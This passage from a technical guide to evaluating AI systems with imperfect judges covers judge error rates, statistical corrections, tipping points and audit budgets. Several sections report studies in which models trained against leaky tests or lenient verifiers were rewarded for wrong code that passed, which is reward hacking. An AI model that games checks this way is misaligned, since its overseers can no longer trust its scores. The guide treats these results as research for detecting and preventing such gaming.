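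*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) found that a judge's errors can hide which of two models is better. It compared a base model with a trained version on 421 coding problems. With one answer per problem, the base model led by 16 points according to the judge and by 22 according to a stricter check that ran the code. With 128 answers per problem, it still led by 16 points on the stricter check, but by only 0.7 according to the judge (95% interval −1.2 to 2.6). If the stricter check was right, the judge's score with 128 answers was too high by 53 points for the base model and 68 for the trained one, and this difference in error hid nearly all of the base model's lead.

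### Evaluating with the scorer used in training

Testing on new tasks isn't enough to confirm that a model has improved if the scorer stays the same. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used one judge for both training and held-out validation, and the two scores rose together. This suggests that the gains extended beyond the training questions, but a fault in the judge could have raised both scores. The paper reports no independent test of the judge and doesn't treat the judge's reliability as settled.

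Grading with a model related to the training judge can cause the same problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained models on rewards from different judges, then had GPT-4o-mini grade their answers on HealthBench, a set of health questions. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, graded the same saved answers.

| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
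|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |

GLM gave every model lower scores, with the largest drops for the two trained on GPT judges. The model trained with GPT-4o had led the one trained with Qwen3 by 2.6 points, but it trailed by 0.5 under GLM's grading. The 0.5-point gap may be noise, but the original lead clearly depended on the choice of grader. GLM's scores aren't gold labels either, so the comparison can't show which grader was closer to the truth.

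### What happened when weak tests set the reward

The faults in ordinary test suites, like those in the coding benchmarks discussed earlier, may do less damage than a check designed to fail. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in two ways on 250 short Python problems. One version was rewarded for passing each problem's original tests, of which there were about three, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests instead. Zhang ran each version five times and preregistered the main comparison.

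The version trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On 292 held-out problems, scored with the larger test sets, it was 0.20 points behind (90% interval from 0.42 ahead to 0.74 behind). Comparing only the training rewards would have made it look clearly better, although the two versions were almost equal in ability.

The held-out scores came from the same kind of tests that rewarded one of the versions, so they could have favoured that version. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models and rescored their held-out answers, requiring each answer to pass both sets of tests. The difference between the two versions changed by at most about 0.1 points.

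During training, the original tests passed 2,821 answers that failed the larger sets. Zhang examined all of them under written rules and found that 1,342 (47.6%) contained wrong code. Most of the others had failed for different reasons:

- the larger test set rejected correct code
- a test used an input that the problem didn't allow
- the code followed a different but reasonable convention
- the code ran out of time or memory

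The 95% interval for the share of wrong code is wide, 36% to 61%, because the failures cluster on a few problems. The share was 68.8% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang recognised more of the other causes of failure. An evaluator who assumed every failure on the larger test set was a real error would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as there were.

A small audit before training predicted which problems would produce false passes. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 answers from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and measured the share that failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes in training. On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about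 half of all false passes.

One likely reason this model did not collapse, as Moya's did, is that only about 15% of its passes were false before training, compared with 56% in Moya's experiment. The false passes were also tied to particular problems, so learning them would have had little effect on new problems. The share of rewarded answers that were false passes showed no detectable growth, and the untrained models already made many of the same mistakes. Zhang also found no growth in runs twice as long, although one of the two models tested had too few runs to detect a modest increase.

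### Comparing flawed scorers with an exact one

Zhang's audit had to allow for errors in the larger test sets. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a task with an exact score. A model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, and names the features of the request that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features mattered. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact score and on seven kinds of degraded scorer, and used the program to score every output.

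Each scorer's selection error, measured before training, is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations of different quality, with a tie counting as half. Where the table gives two true scores, they come from separate runs. The model scored 0.731 before training.

| Scorer used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
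| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks whether the reasons are sufficient, not whether all are relevant | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

In the first run with the scorer that didn't check relevance, the final proxy score was 0.940 and the true score was 0.667. By contrast, a scorer using an outdated version of the policy gave scores more than 0.3 too low, but the models trained on it reached 0.875 and 0.840. That scorer still put most explanations in the right order, much like the proxy with a constant offset.

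Selection error alone doesn't predict the harm. The scorer that checked only the decision was no better than a coin flip at ranking explanations, but it soon gave every output full marks. When all scores are equal, this kind of training has nothing to learn from, and 137 of the 150 steps had no effect. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fitted the relationship

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

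where damage is the loss in true score compared with training on the exact scorer, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of steps in which the scores differed. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.81 for scorers that were too generous on average and 0.77 for those that were too harsh. This doesn't make harsh scorers safe. Random errors on 30% of features made the scorer too harsh, and the resulting model was about as bad as any.

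They repeated the experiments with different software and two different models. The scorer that ignored relevance did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Measuring selection error before training can therefore help an evaluator decide which scorer to distrust, but not predict how much harm that scorer will do.

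One of the degraded scorers was a language model, Claude Haiku. Its selection error was 0.090, and the model trained on its scores reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact scorer. This was a single run, but it suggests that a judge can provide a good training signal when it ranks outputs well.

### Testing reward models with changes of style

An evaluator can also test whether a reward model's preferences survive changes that shouldn't matter. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, used pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They measured a reward model's confidence in the better response as

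$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the better and worse responses. They then altered the prompt or the responses and tested whether this confidence dropped by more than chance would explain. Comparing each pair with its own altered copy makes small drops easier to detect.

They tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change and report that 21 had weaknesses, though their results for chat show at least one significant drop for 22. These are the numbers affected by some of the changes:

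| Change | Reward models with a significant drop (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Translating the responses | 22 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 20 |
| Adding typing errors to the prompt | 11 |
| Making the responses longer | 4 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that changes to responses are a bigger risk than noise in prompts. This holds for wording and language, but not for length. The reward models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

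A drop in a reward model's confidence is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong, because the model can become less confident and still prefer the better response. Some drops may be justified, since replacing a word with a clumsy synonym can make a good response worse.

To see whether the weaknesses affected training, Zang and colleagues used each of ten reward models to train one model on ordinary data and another on altered data. GPT-5 then compared the two models' responses, which is also a proxy judgment. The greater a reward model's weakness, the worse the model trained on altered data did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation probably overstates the relationship, because they picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk and left out those in between.

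### Choosing which accepted outputs to check

A stronger check, such as a full test suite or an expert, often costs too much to apply to every output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to use a limited number of these checks during training. Their model wrote 16 answers to each coding problem, and training reinforced each answer according to how far its score exceeded the average for that problem. If $k$ of $K$ answers pass, and the rest fail with equal scores, the strength of the push toward a passing answer is

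$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

With 16 answers, this is 3.75 if only one passes and 0.25 if 15 pass. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has the most effect when few others pass. Li and colleagues ran the stronger check on accepted answers one problem at a time, starting with the problems that had the fewest passes, until they had checked about a third of all accepted answers.

They also gave each wrong answer they caught a score well below that of an ordinary failure. If every accepted answer to a problem is wrong, marking them as ordinary failures gives all the answers to that problem the same score, so training doesn't steer the model away from the wrongly accepted ones. When caught answers were scored as ordinary failures, checking the problems with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random problems.

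| Accepted answers sent to the stronger check | Wrongly accepted answers late in training, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual answers at random | 46% to 56% |
| All accepted answers to random problems | 36% to 52% |
| All accepted answers to the problems with the fewest passes | close to 0% |

The successful method also needed only about half as many checks as the random methods, because fewer answers passed once wrong answers became rare. Checking a fifth of the accepted answers was enough, but checking a tenth wasn't. On a second task, number puzzles, checking 28% as many answers as a full audit gave held-out accuracy within about two points of the full audit's.

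Moya and colleagues had more success with random checks. Checking a random quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness from 30.5% to 95.2%, with an average of 72 checks. Checking every accepted answer raised it to 97.2% but took 293 checks. Their random checks probably worked better because they gave each caught error four times the weight, to stand for the errors they hadn't checked. Li and colleagues tried a similar weighting on the number puzzles. It removed most wrong passes, but the models ended up 6 to 12 points less accurate on new puzzles than with Li and colleagues' own method, apparently because the weighted corrections were noisier.

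Checking the answers that are most useful for correcting a model can bias an estimate of the scorer's error rate. Early in one of Li's coding runs, 62.5% of the answers checked under the targeted method were wrong, compared with 45.9% when the problems were chosen at random. Reporting 62.5% as the scorer's error rate among accepted answers would overstate how often it was wrong. It is safer to reserve some checks for a random sample and use only those for the estimate.

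### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of the models in these training experiments had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, which is very small by late-2026 standards. The tasks were short, and some runs lasted only 20 to 40 steps. The proof that wrongly accepted answers can't be detected from training logs holds for models of any size. The amount of damage, however, depends on the setting. It ranged from almost none in Zhang's study to nearly total in Moya's, and it changed severalfold when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the same task with different software.

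Larger models could do better because they solve more tasks correctly, which leaves fewer wrong answers to reinforce, but they could do worse if they find errors in a scorer that small models never reach. Zhang cites evidence that reward hacking increases with task length, but none of these experiments tested that.

Budgeted auditing also needs a reliable stronger check, which may be harder to find for the most capable models. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked two large models to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. When a small model had written the programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the correct one higher in 89% of pairs of one correct and one wrong program, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro did so in 79%. On programs they had written themselves, the figures were 62% and 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Each did about as badly on the other's programs, so the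 problem doesn't seem to be leniency toward their own work. The test covered only two judges and one benchmark, but it suggests that a judge that catches a small model's errors may miss many made by a model as capable as itself.

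## Correcting for judge error and finding where the verdict flips

An evaluator who has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate what the score would have been without the judge's errors. They can also work out how large the errors would have to be to change the verdict.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct outputs, $p$ the share that the judge passes, and Se and Sp the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge passes correct outputs at the rate Se and incorrect ones at the rate $1 - \text{Sp}$, so

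$$p = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1 - \text{Sp})(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It reverses the calculation that Feng and colleagues use to convert a bar to the judge's scale.

Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on both systems' outputs.

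| System | Judged passes (of 400) | Corrected judged passes | Verified passes (of 600) | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 | 371 | 420 | 791 |
| B | 260 | 257 | 450 | 707 |

A gains 31 passes because most of its outputs are correct, which gives the judge many chances to fail a correct output and few to pass an incorrect one. The judge's errors on B nearly cancel. With these error rates, the judge's score is accurate on average only for a system that gets two thirds of the tasks right. It is too high for weaker systems and too low for stronger ones.

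The correction depends heavily on the error rates. The expert review of A's outputs described earlier gave a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 59%. Correcting with those rates gives A a judged total of 318 and an overall total of 738, so A would miss the release bar of 750 instead of clearing it by 41.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose decisions are unrelated to correctness. A one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a 1.4-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.7, and a ten-point error when J is 0.1.

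### Uncertainty in the error rates

Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of gold labels, so the corrected score is less certain than the number of judged tasks suggests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its standard error is

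$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judged outputs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs with gold labels.

If the error rates were estimated from 100 incorrect and 100 correct outputs, the 95% interval for A's corrected judged passes is 337 to 400. With the verified results held fixed, A's total is between 757 and 820, so even the low end is just above the threshold. If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, the interval for the judged passes would shrink to about 351 to 391.

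About 70% of the variance for A comes from the uncertainty in sensitivity, and less than 1% from the uncertainty in specificity, because nearly all of A's outputs are correct. The evaluator should therefore spend more of the labelling budget on correct outputs. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges with low error rates:

$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Se}}}\; m_1$$

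For A, the rule gives about one incorrect output for every four correct ones. Labeling 40 incorrect and 160 correct outputs, instead of 100 of each, reduces the margin of error from about 37 tasks to 32. For B, the rule gives about three incorrect outputs for every four correct ones. The rule depends on error rates that the evaluator doesn't yet know, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten outputs of each kind.

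Evaluators can choose outputs by gold label only once the labels exist, so the rule is easiest to follow with verified tasks, whose results are already available. Choosing outputs by the judge's decision instead would distort both error rates unless the evaluator reweights the sample as described earlier.

The resulting intervals can contain the true value as often as they should and still be too wide to be useful. Lee and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena votes for six early chatbots, using 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so it would be impossible to separate systems that are close together on a leaderboard.

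Ignoring the judge may even be better. If experts labelled a random 100 of A's judged outputs, their acceptance rate alone would estimate how many of A's judged outputs pass to within about 20 tasks. The judge's corrected score, which uses 200 labels, estimates it to within 37. Lee and colleagues show that the correction has the greatest advantage over direct labelling when a system gets about half of the tasks right. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction has an advantage only when both exceed about 85%.

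### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses gold labels from experts on a random sample of the outputs being scored. It measures the difference between the judge's and experts' pass rates on that sample, then adjusts the judge's pass rate on the remaining outputs by that difference.

Suppose experts label 100 of A's 400 judged outputs and accept 90, while the judge passed 82 of the same 100. The judge passed 258 of the other 300, or 86%. PPI adds the 8-point difference from the labeled sample to this 86% and estimates A's true pass rate as 94%. The experts' labels alone would give 90%.

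A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the experts' acceptance rate, and the two terms in brackets are the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled outputs and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. With the error rates assumed above, the best $\lambda$ for A is about 0.27, so the estimate is 90 + 0.27 × (86 − 82), or about 91%.

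*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. For the running example with 100 random labels per system, the formulas imply the following 95% margins of error.

| Method | A's judged passes | B's judged passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±20 | ±38 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±42 | ±49 |
| PPI | ±30 | ±36 |
| PPI++ | ±18 | ±30 |

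For A, ordinary PPI is worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge makes more mistakes than A does. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge little weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen if the labelled outputs are a random sample of those being scored.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen to PPI because PPI requires the share of correct outputs to be the same in the gold-labeled and judge-scored sets, and it often isn't. Suppose the evaluator takes the gold labels from A's verified tasks, of which A got 70% right. A judge with the assumed error rates would pass 69% of those outputs, so it would appear to understate A's success rate by only one point. PPI would then estimate that A got 344 of the judge-scored tasks right, when the true number is 371. Rogan–Gladen would still give 371, because it requires only the judge's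 error rates to be the same in both sets.

The choice of method therefore depends mostly on where the labels come from. PPI++ is better when experts have labelled a random sample of each system's judged outputs. Rogan–Gladen can use labels from other tasks, but only if the judge is equally accurate on those tasks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses the judge's error rates in its estimate, and includes a version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output.

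The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* describes a method that can also help explain the judge's errors. It fits a Bayesian generalised linear model, which predicts each score from properties of the grader and the output. A simple version for pass-or-fail scores might be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})} = a_{\text{system}} + b_{\text{grader}} + c_{\text{grader, system}} + d_{\text{grader}} \times \text{length}$$

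If people and a judge grade some of the same outputs, $b$ shows whether the judge is more lenient than the people, $c$ whether it favours a particular system, and $d$ whether length influences it more. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a very similar framework and adds that an evaluator can simulate the results with the biases removed, without regrading anything.

Such a model can remove only the biases it explicitly includes, whereas PPI corrects the average error whatever its cause. The model is more useful for finding out why a judge and the experts disagree. Without human grades, it can show how judges differ but not which is right.

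### Equal errors and system-dependent errors

If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the terms for leniency cancel when one pass rate is subtracted from the other:

$$p_A - p_B = J\,(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The observed gap is therefore smaller than the true gap but has the same direction, as long as J is positive. In the running example, A's observed lead of 80 on the judged tasks corresponds to a true lead of about 114.

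In a mixed evaluation, judge errors can change the winner even when the error rates are the same for both systems, because they shrink the difference on judged tasks but not on verified ones. If B's lead on the verified tasks were 100 instead of 30, B would win by 20 on the observed scores, but A would win by 14 after correction.

System-dependent judge error can reverse a comparison even when every task is judged. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a formula for comparing an old version of a product with a new one. The main subject of the paper is whether evaluation gains predict gains with real users, but the formula concerns only the judge:

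$$\text{observed gain} = J_{\text{old}} \times \text{true gain} + \Delta\text{Se}\;\theta_{\text{new}} - \Delta\text{Sp}\,(1 - \theta_{\text{new}})$$

$\Delta\text{Se}$ and $\Delta\text{Sp}$ are the changes in the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old version to the new one. In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, so J is 0.85. The new version gets 65% of tasks right, a true gain of 2.0 points. But the judge is three points less sensitive to the new version's correct outputs, perhaps because it penalizes their style. The observed gain is 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points, so the evaluation reports a small loss when the new version is actually better.

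Adding tasks doesn't correct the judge's bias and can make the wrong verdict more likely. Schultzberg considers a true gain of 1.6 points with the same three-point drop in sensitivity. With 1,000 tasks per version, the judge's scores favor the worse version 58% of the time. The same arithmetic gives about 76% with 10,000 tasks and 99% with 100,000, because a larger sample reduces the noise that sometimes offset the bias.

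If an evaluator knows only that neither error rate changed by more than some amount $\bar\eta$, the true gain lies between (observed gain − $\bar\eta$)/J and (observed gain + $\bar\eta$)/J. For an observed loss of 0.25 points and an $\bar\eta$ of three points, the range is −3.8 to +3.2 points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the new version is better.

A judge can also penalise systems for being more accurate than it is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can reverse an entire ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and grades other systems by whether they give the same answers. One system gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets them right plus 15 more. The judge marks a system wrong each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes, so the first system scores 95 with 85 right answers, and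 the second scores 85 with 95 right answers.

### A correction that made the comparison worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these corrections on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the gold labels for a third of the questions to estimate the judge's errors.

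On biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

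The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma counted this gap as a difference in ability and magnified it. Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the interval became too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value. A second judge gave similar results with the same labelled questions.

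If a test finds no significant difference between a judge's error rates on two models, the difference may still be too large to ignore in a close comparison. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Yet correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

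Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with intervals. The gaps may be larger here than in a typical evaluation because the judges couldn't see the final answers, which made their task harder than usual. But the gaps show that a judge's sensitivity can differ by more than 20 points between two ordinary models.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is the smallest amount of judge error that would overturn the verdict. An evaluator can calculate it without gold labels, then ask whether that much error is plausible. The answer depends on which kinds of error the calculation allows.

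The simplest calculation assumes that the judge's only errors are wrongful passes. As calculated earlier, eleven wrongful passes would put A below the release bar, which is 3.2% of its 340 judged passes. To reverse the ranking, A would need 51 more wrongful passes than B, or 15% of A's judged passes if B has none. If the same share of each system's judged passes were wrong, that share would have to reach about 64% to reverse the ranking.

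The error model used for the correction also allows wrongful failures. Let $\theta^*$ be the true pass rate on A's judged tasks at which the verdict changes. The specificity at the tipping point is

$$\text{Sp}^* = 1 - \frac{p - \text{Se}\,\theta^*}{1 - \theta^*}$$

A needs 330 correct judged outputs to reach the bar, so $\theta^*$ is 0.825. With sensitivity still at 0.9, A misses the bar if the judge's specificity on A's outputs is below about 0.39. A ranks below B, whose corrected total is 707, only if A has fewer than about 287 correct judged outputs. With B's error rates fixed, this happens only if specificity on A's outputs falls to about 0.28.

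These answers look very different from 11 and 51 because wrongful failures offset wrongful passes.

| Tipping point in the error model | Wrongful passes | Wrongful failures | Passes overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the release bar | 43 | 33 | 10 |
| A level with B: A's outputs | 82 | 29 | 53 |
| A level with B: B's outputs | 29 | 26 | 3 |

In both calculations, the verdict changes when the judge has overstated A's total by more than ten, or by more than 50 relative to B's. The number of wrongful passes needed to do this depends on how many correct outputs the judge fails.

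The assumed sensitivity therefore matters a great deal.

| Sensitivity on A's outputs | A misses the bar if specificity is below | B ranks first if specificity on A's outputs is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

### Comparing tipping points with measured error rates

The release verdict looks weak. In the earlier expert review, 5 of 50 sampled passes were wrong, and even the lower end of the 95% interval, about 4%, is above 3.2%. A can clear the bar only if wrongful failures offset most of the wrongful passes. At the review's sensitivity of 96%, this requires a specificity above about 0.67, but the review measured 0.59. A therefore probably misses the bar, though the interval for specificity, roughly 0.40 to 0.80, is wide enough that A could still clear it.

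Published error rates suggest that the two kinds of error seldom cancel completely. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small judges were wrongful passes. At that ratio, the judge would overstate A's total by 11 if it made between 37 and 55 errors on A's 400 outputs (9% to 14%). But the ratio depends on how many outputs are incorrect, so it may not apply to a system as accurate as A.

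The ranking changes only if the judge rejects as few as 28% of A's incorrect outputs (a specificity of 0.28) while still rejecting 80% of B's. A specificity of 0.28 is low but not unusual. Most judges in Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback, and Fiedler's specificities ranged from 0.28 to 0.92 across four subjects, two judges and two models. However, the gap between A and B would have to be 52 points, and the largest gap Fiedler found between two models was 16 points.

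That comparison makes the ranking look safer than it is, because it holds the judge's error rates on B fixed. If the judge's rates on A stay at 0.9 and 0.8 but its sensitivity on B is below about 0.73, more than 341 of B's judged outputs are actually correct, and B wins. That is a 17-point gap in sensitivity, smaller than the 24-point gap Fiedler found on biology. A judge that often fails B's correct answers is a more plausible threat to the ranking than one that passes most of A's wrong answers.

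If the judge's sensitivity on B's outputs is 0.9, about 26 of B's 140 judged failures (18%) are actually correct. At the tipping point, where the verdict flips, about 93 are (66%). Experts could usually distinguish these two cases by reading a random sample of 30 of the judged failures.

An evaluator should calculate tipping points for each system and each kind of error, and not rely on the most reassuring one. Small changes in several error rates at once can also overturn a verdict that survives a large change in any one of them.

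### Injecting random errors

Another way to test a verdict is to add errors to the judge's results and see whether the verdict changes. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) did this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, a study of how people and AI models shape goals together. Language models had labelled who contributed what in 638 conversations, and 92% to 97% of the labels were right in a manual check, depending on the kind of label.

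Kim and colleagues then corrupted between 5% and 30% of the labels at random, using the kinds of mistake found in the manual check, and repeated this 300 times at each rate. Three of their four main findings held in every trial. The fourth, that the AI's indirect influence on users' requests grows during a conversation, held in 98% of trials at a 10% error rate and 86% at 30%.

This is good evidence that scattered mistakes didn't produce those findings, but much weaker evidence that systematic mistakes didn't. If the judge tends to credit the user with the AI's ideas, random corruption won't reproduce that bias, because it will produce about as many mistakes in the other direction. Basing the simulated mistakes on observed categories doesn't solve this unless the simulation also preserves how often each kind of mistake occurs and whom it favours.

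In the running example, the verdict depends heavily on which judged results are wrong. Changing 51 of A's judged passes to failures, just 6.4% of the 800 judged results, would put B ahead. If the evaluator instead reversed 6.4% of the judged results at random, A would still lead by about 40 passes on average and would almost never lose.

Random injection also adds new errors without removing the old ones. Reversing a random 10% of the judged results would reduce A's total from 760 to about 732, below the bar, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction with equal error rates raised it to 791. A failed injection test therefore shows that the verdict couldn't withstand more noise, but doesn't show that the existing noise produced it.

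A better simulation draws a separate sensitivity and specificity for each system from the ranges that the gold labels support, corrects both scores, and counts how often the verdict changes. With few gold labels, those ranges will be wide, and the simulation will show that the verdict is uncertain.

### How many gold labels a judge can save

Since system-dependent errors are common, each new system needs some gold labels of its own. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much a judge can reduce that number. With unlimited judge scores, the largest possible gain in effective sample size is

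$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold labels on that system's outputs. They prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the system is correct. A judge no more accurate than the system it grades can therefore save at most half of the gold labels.

If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the evaluator often can't tell whether a reported failure is the system's mistake or the judge's.

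In the running example, the judge is right about 89% of A's outputs, while A is right on 93% of the tasks, so the limit applies to A. The gain is only 1.34, so 100 gold labels plus the judge are worth at most 134 gold labels alone. The judge is right about 86% of B's outputs, while B is right on 64% of the tasks, so the limit doesn't apply to B, but the gain is still only 1.98.

The result assumes that outputs are either right or wrong, that the gold labels cover a random sample, and that the method is unbiased however the judge's errors relate to particular questions. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, but only for PPI. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the system's is most meaningful when judging a task is about as hard as doing it.

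A judge can save more ground-truth labels when checking is easier than doing, as when it compares an answer with a reference. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system, the most that PPI can multiply the effective sample rises from two to four. A judge is also more useful for grading systems much weaker than itself. In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no judging more than doubled the effective sample only when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the mathematical limit also applies to newer ones.

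High agreement with gold labels doesn't remove the limit. A judge that agrees with them 90% of the time can still overstate one system's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10, so 90% agreement alone guarantees the right order only for systems more than 20 points apart. Such a judge can also save no labels at all. For example, if a system is right about 94% of the time, a judge that passes 95% of its outputs regardless of whether they are correct will agree with the gold labels about 90% of the time.

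Reusing error rates from an earlier system can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, because it adds information from outside the new system's sample. But this works only if the judge has the same error rates on both systems, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. Checking it requires gold labels from the new system.

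## Reporting and acting on a verdict that rests on a proxy

A reader who sees only "A beats B, 760 to 710" can't tell that B led on the items with verified answers. An evaluator who has traced the scores and measured the judge's errors knows this, and should report the verified result before the judged one.

| What to state | Detail that is easy to leave out |
|---|---|
| The verdict | The decision it is for, and the corrected score if it differs from the raw one |
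| The result on verified checks alone | The number of tasks, and what the checks don't cover |
| The judged result | The judge's version and prompt, and any outputs it failed to score |
| Which component was decisive | A separate answer for each verdict, such as a ranking and a bar |
| The judge's error rates | Separate rates for each system, with the number of gold labels |
| The tipping point | Whether it counts wrongful passes alone or the excess of wrongful passes over wrongful failures |
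| What a changed judge did | Every judge tried, including any that disagreed |

In the running example, experts had reviewed only A's judged outputs. Suppose they now review 50 of B's judged passes and 50 of its judged failures, reject 6 of the passes and accept 9 of the failures. The judge's sensitivity on B is then about 90% and its specificity about 79%, and B's corrected judged total is 254. Suppose also that a replacement judge passes 24 fewer outputs from each system. The evaluator could then write:

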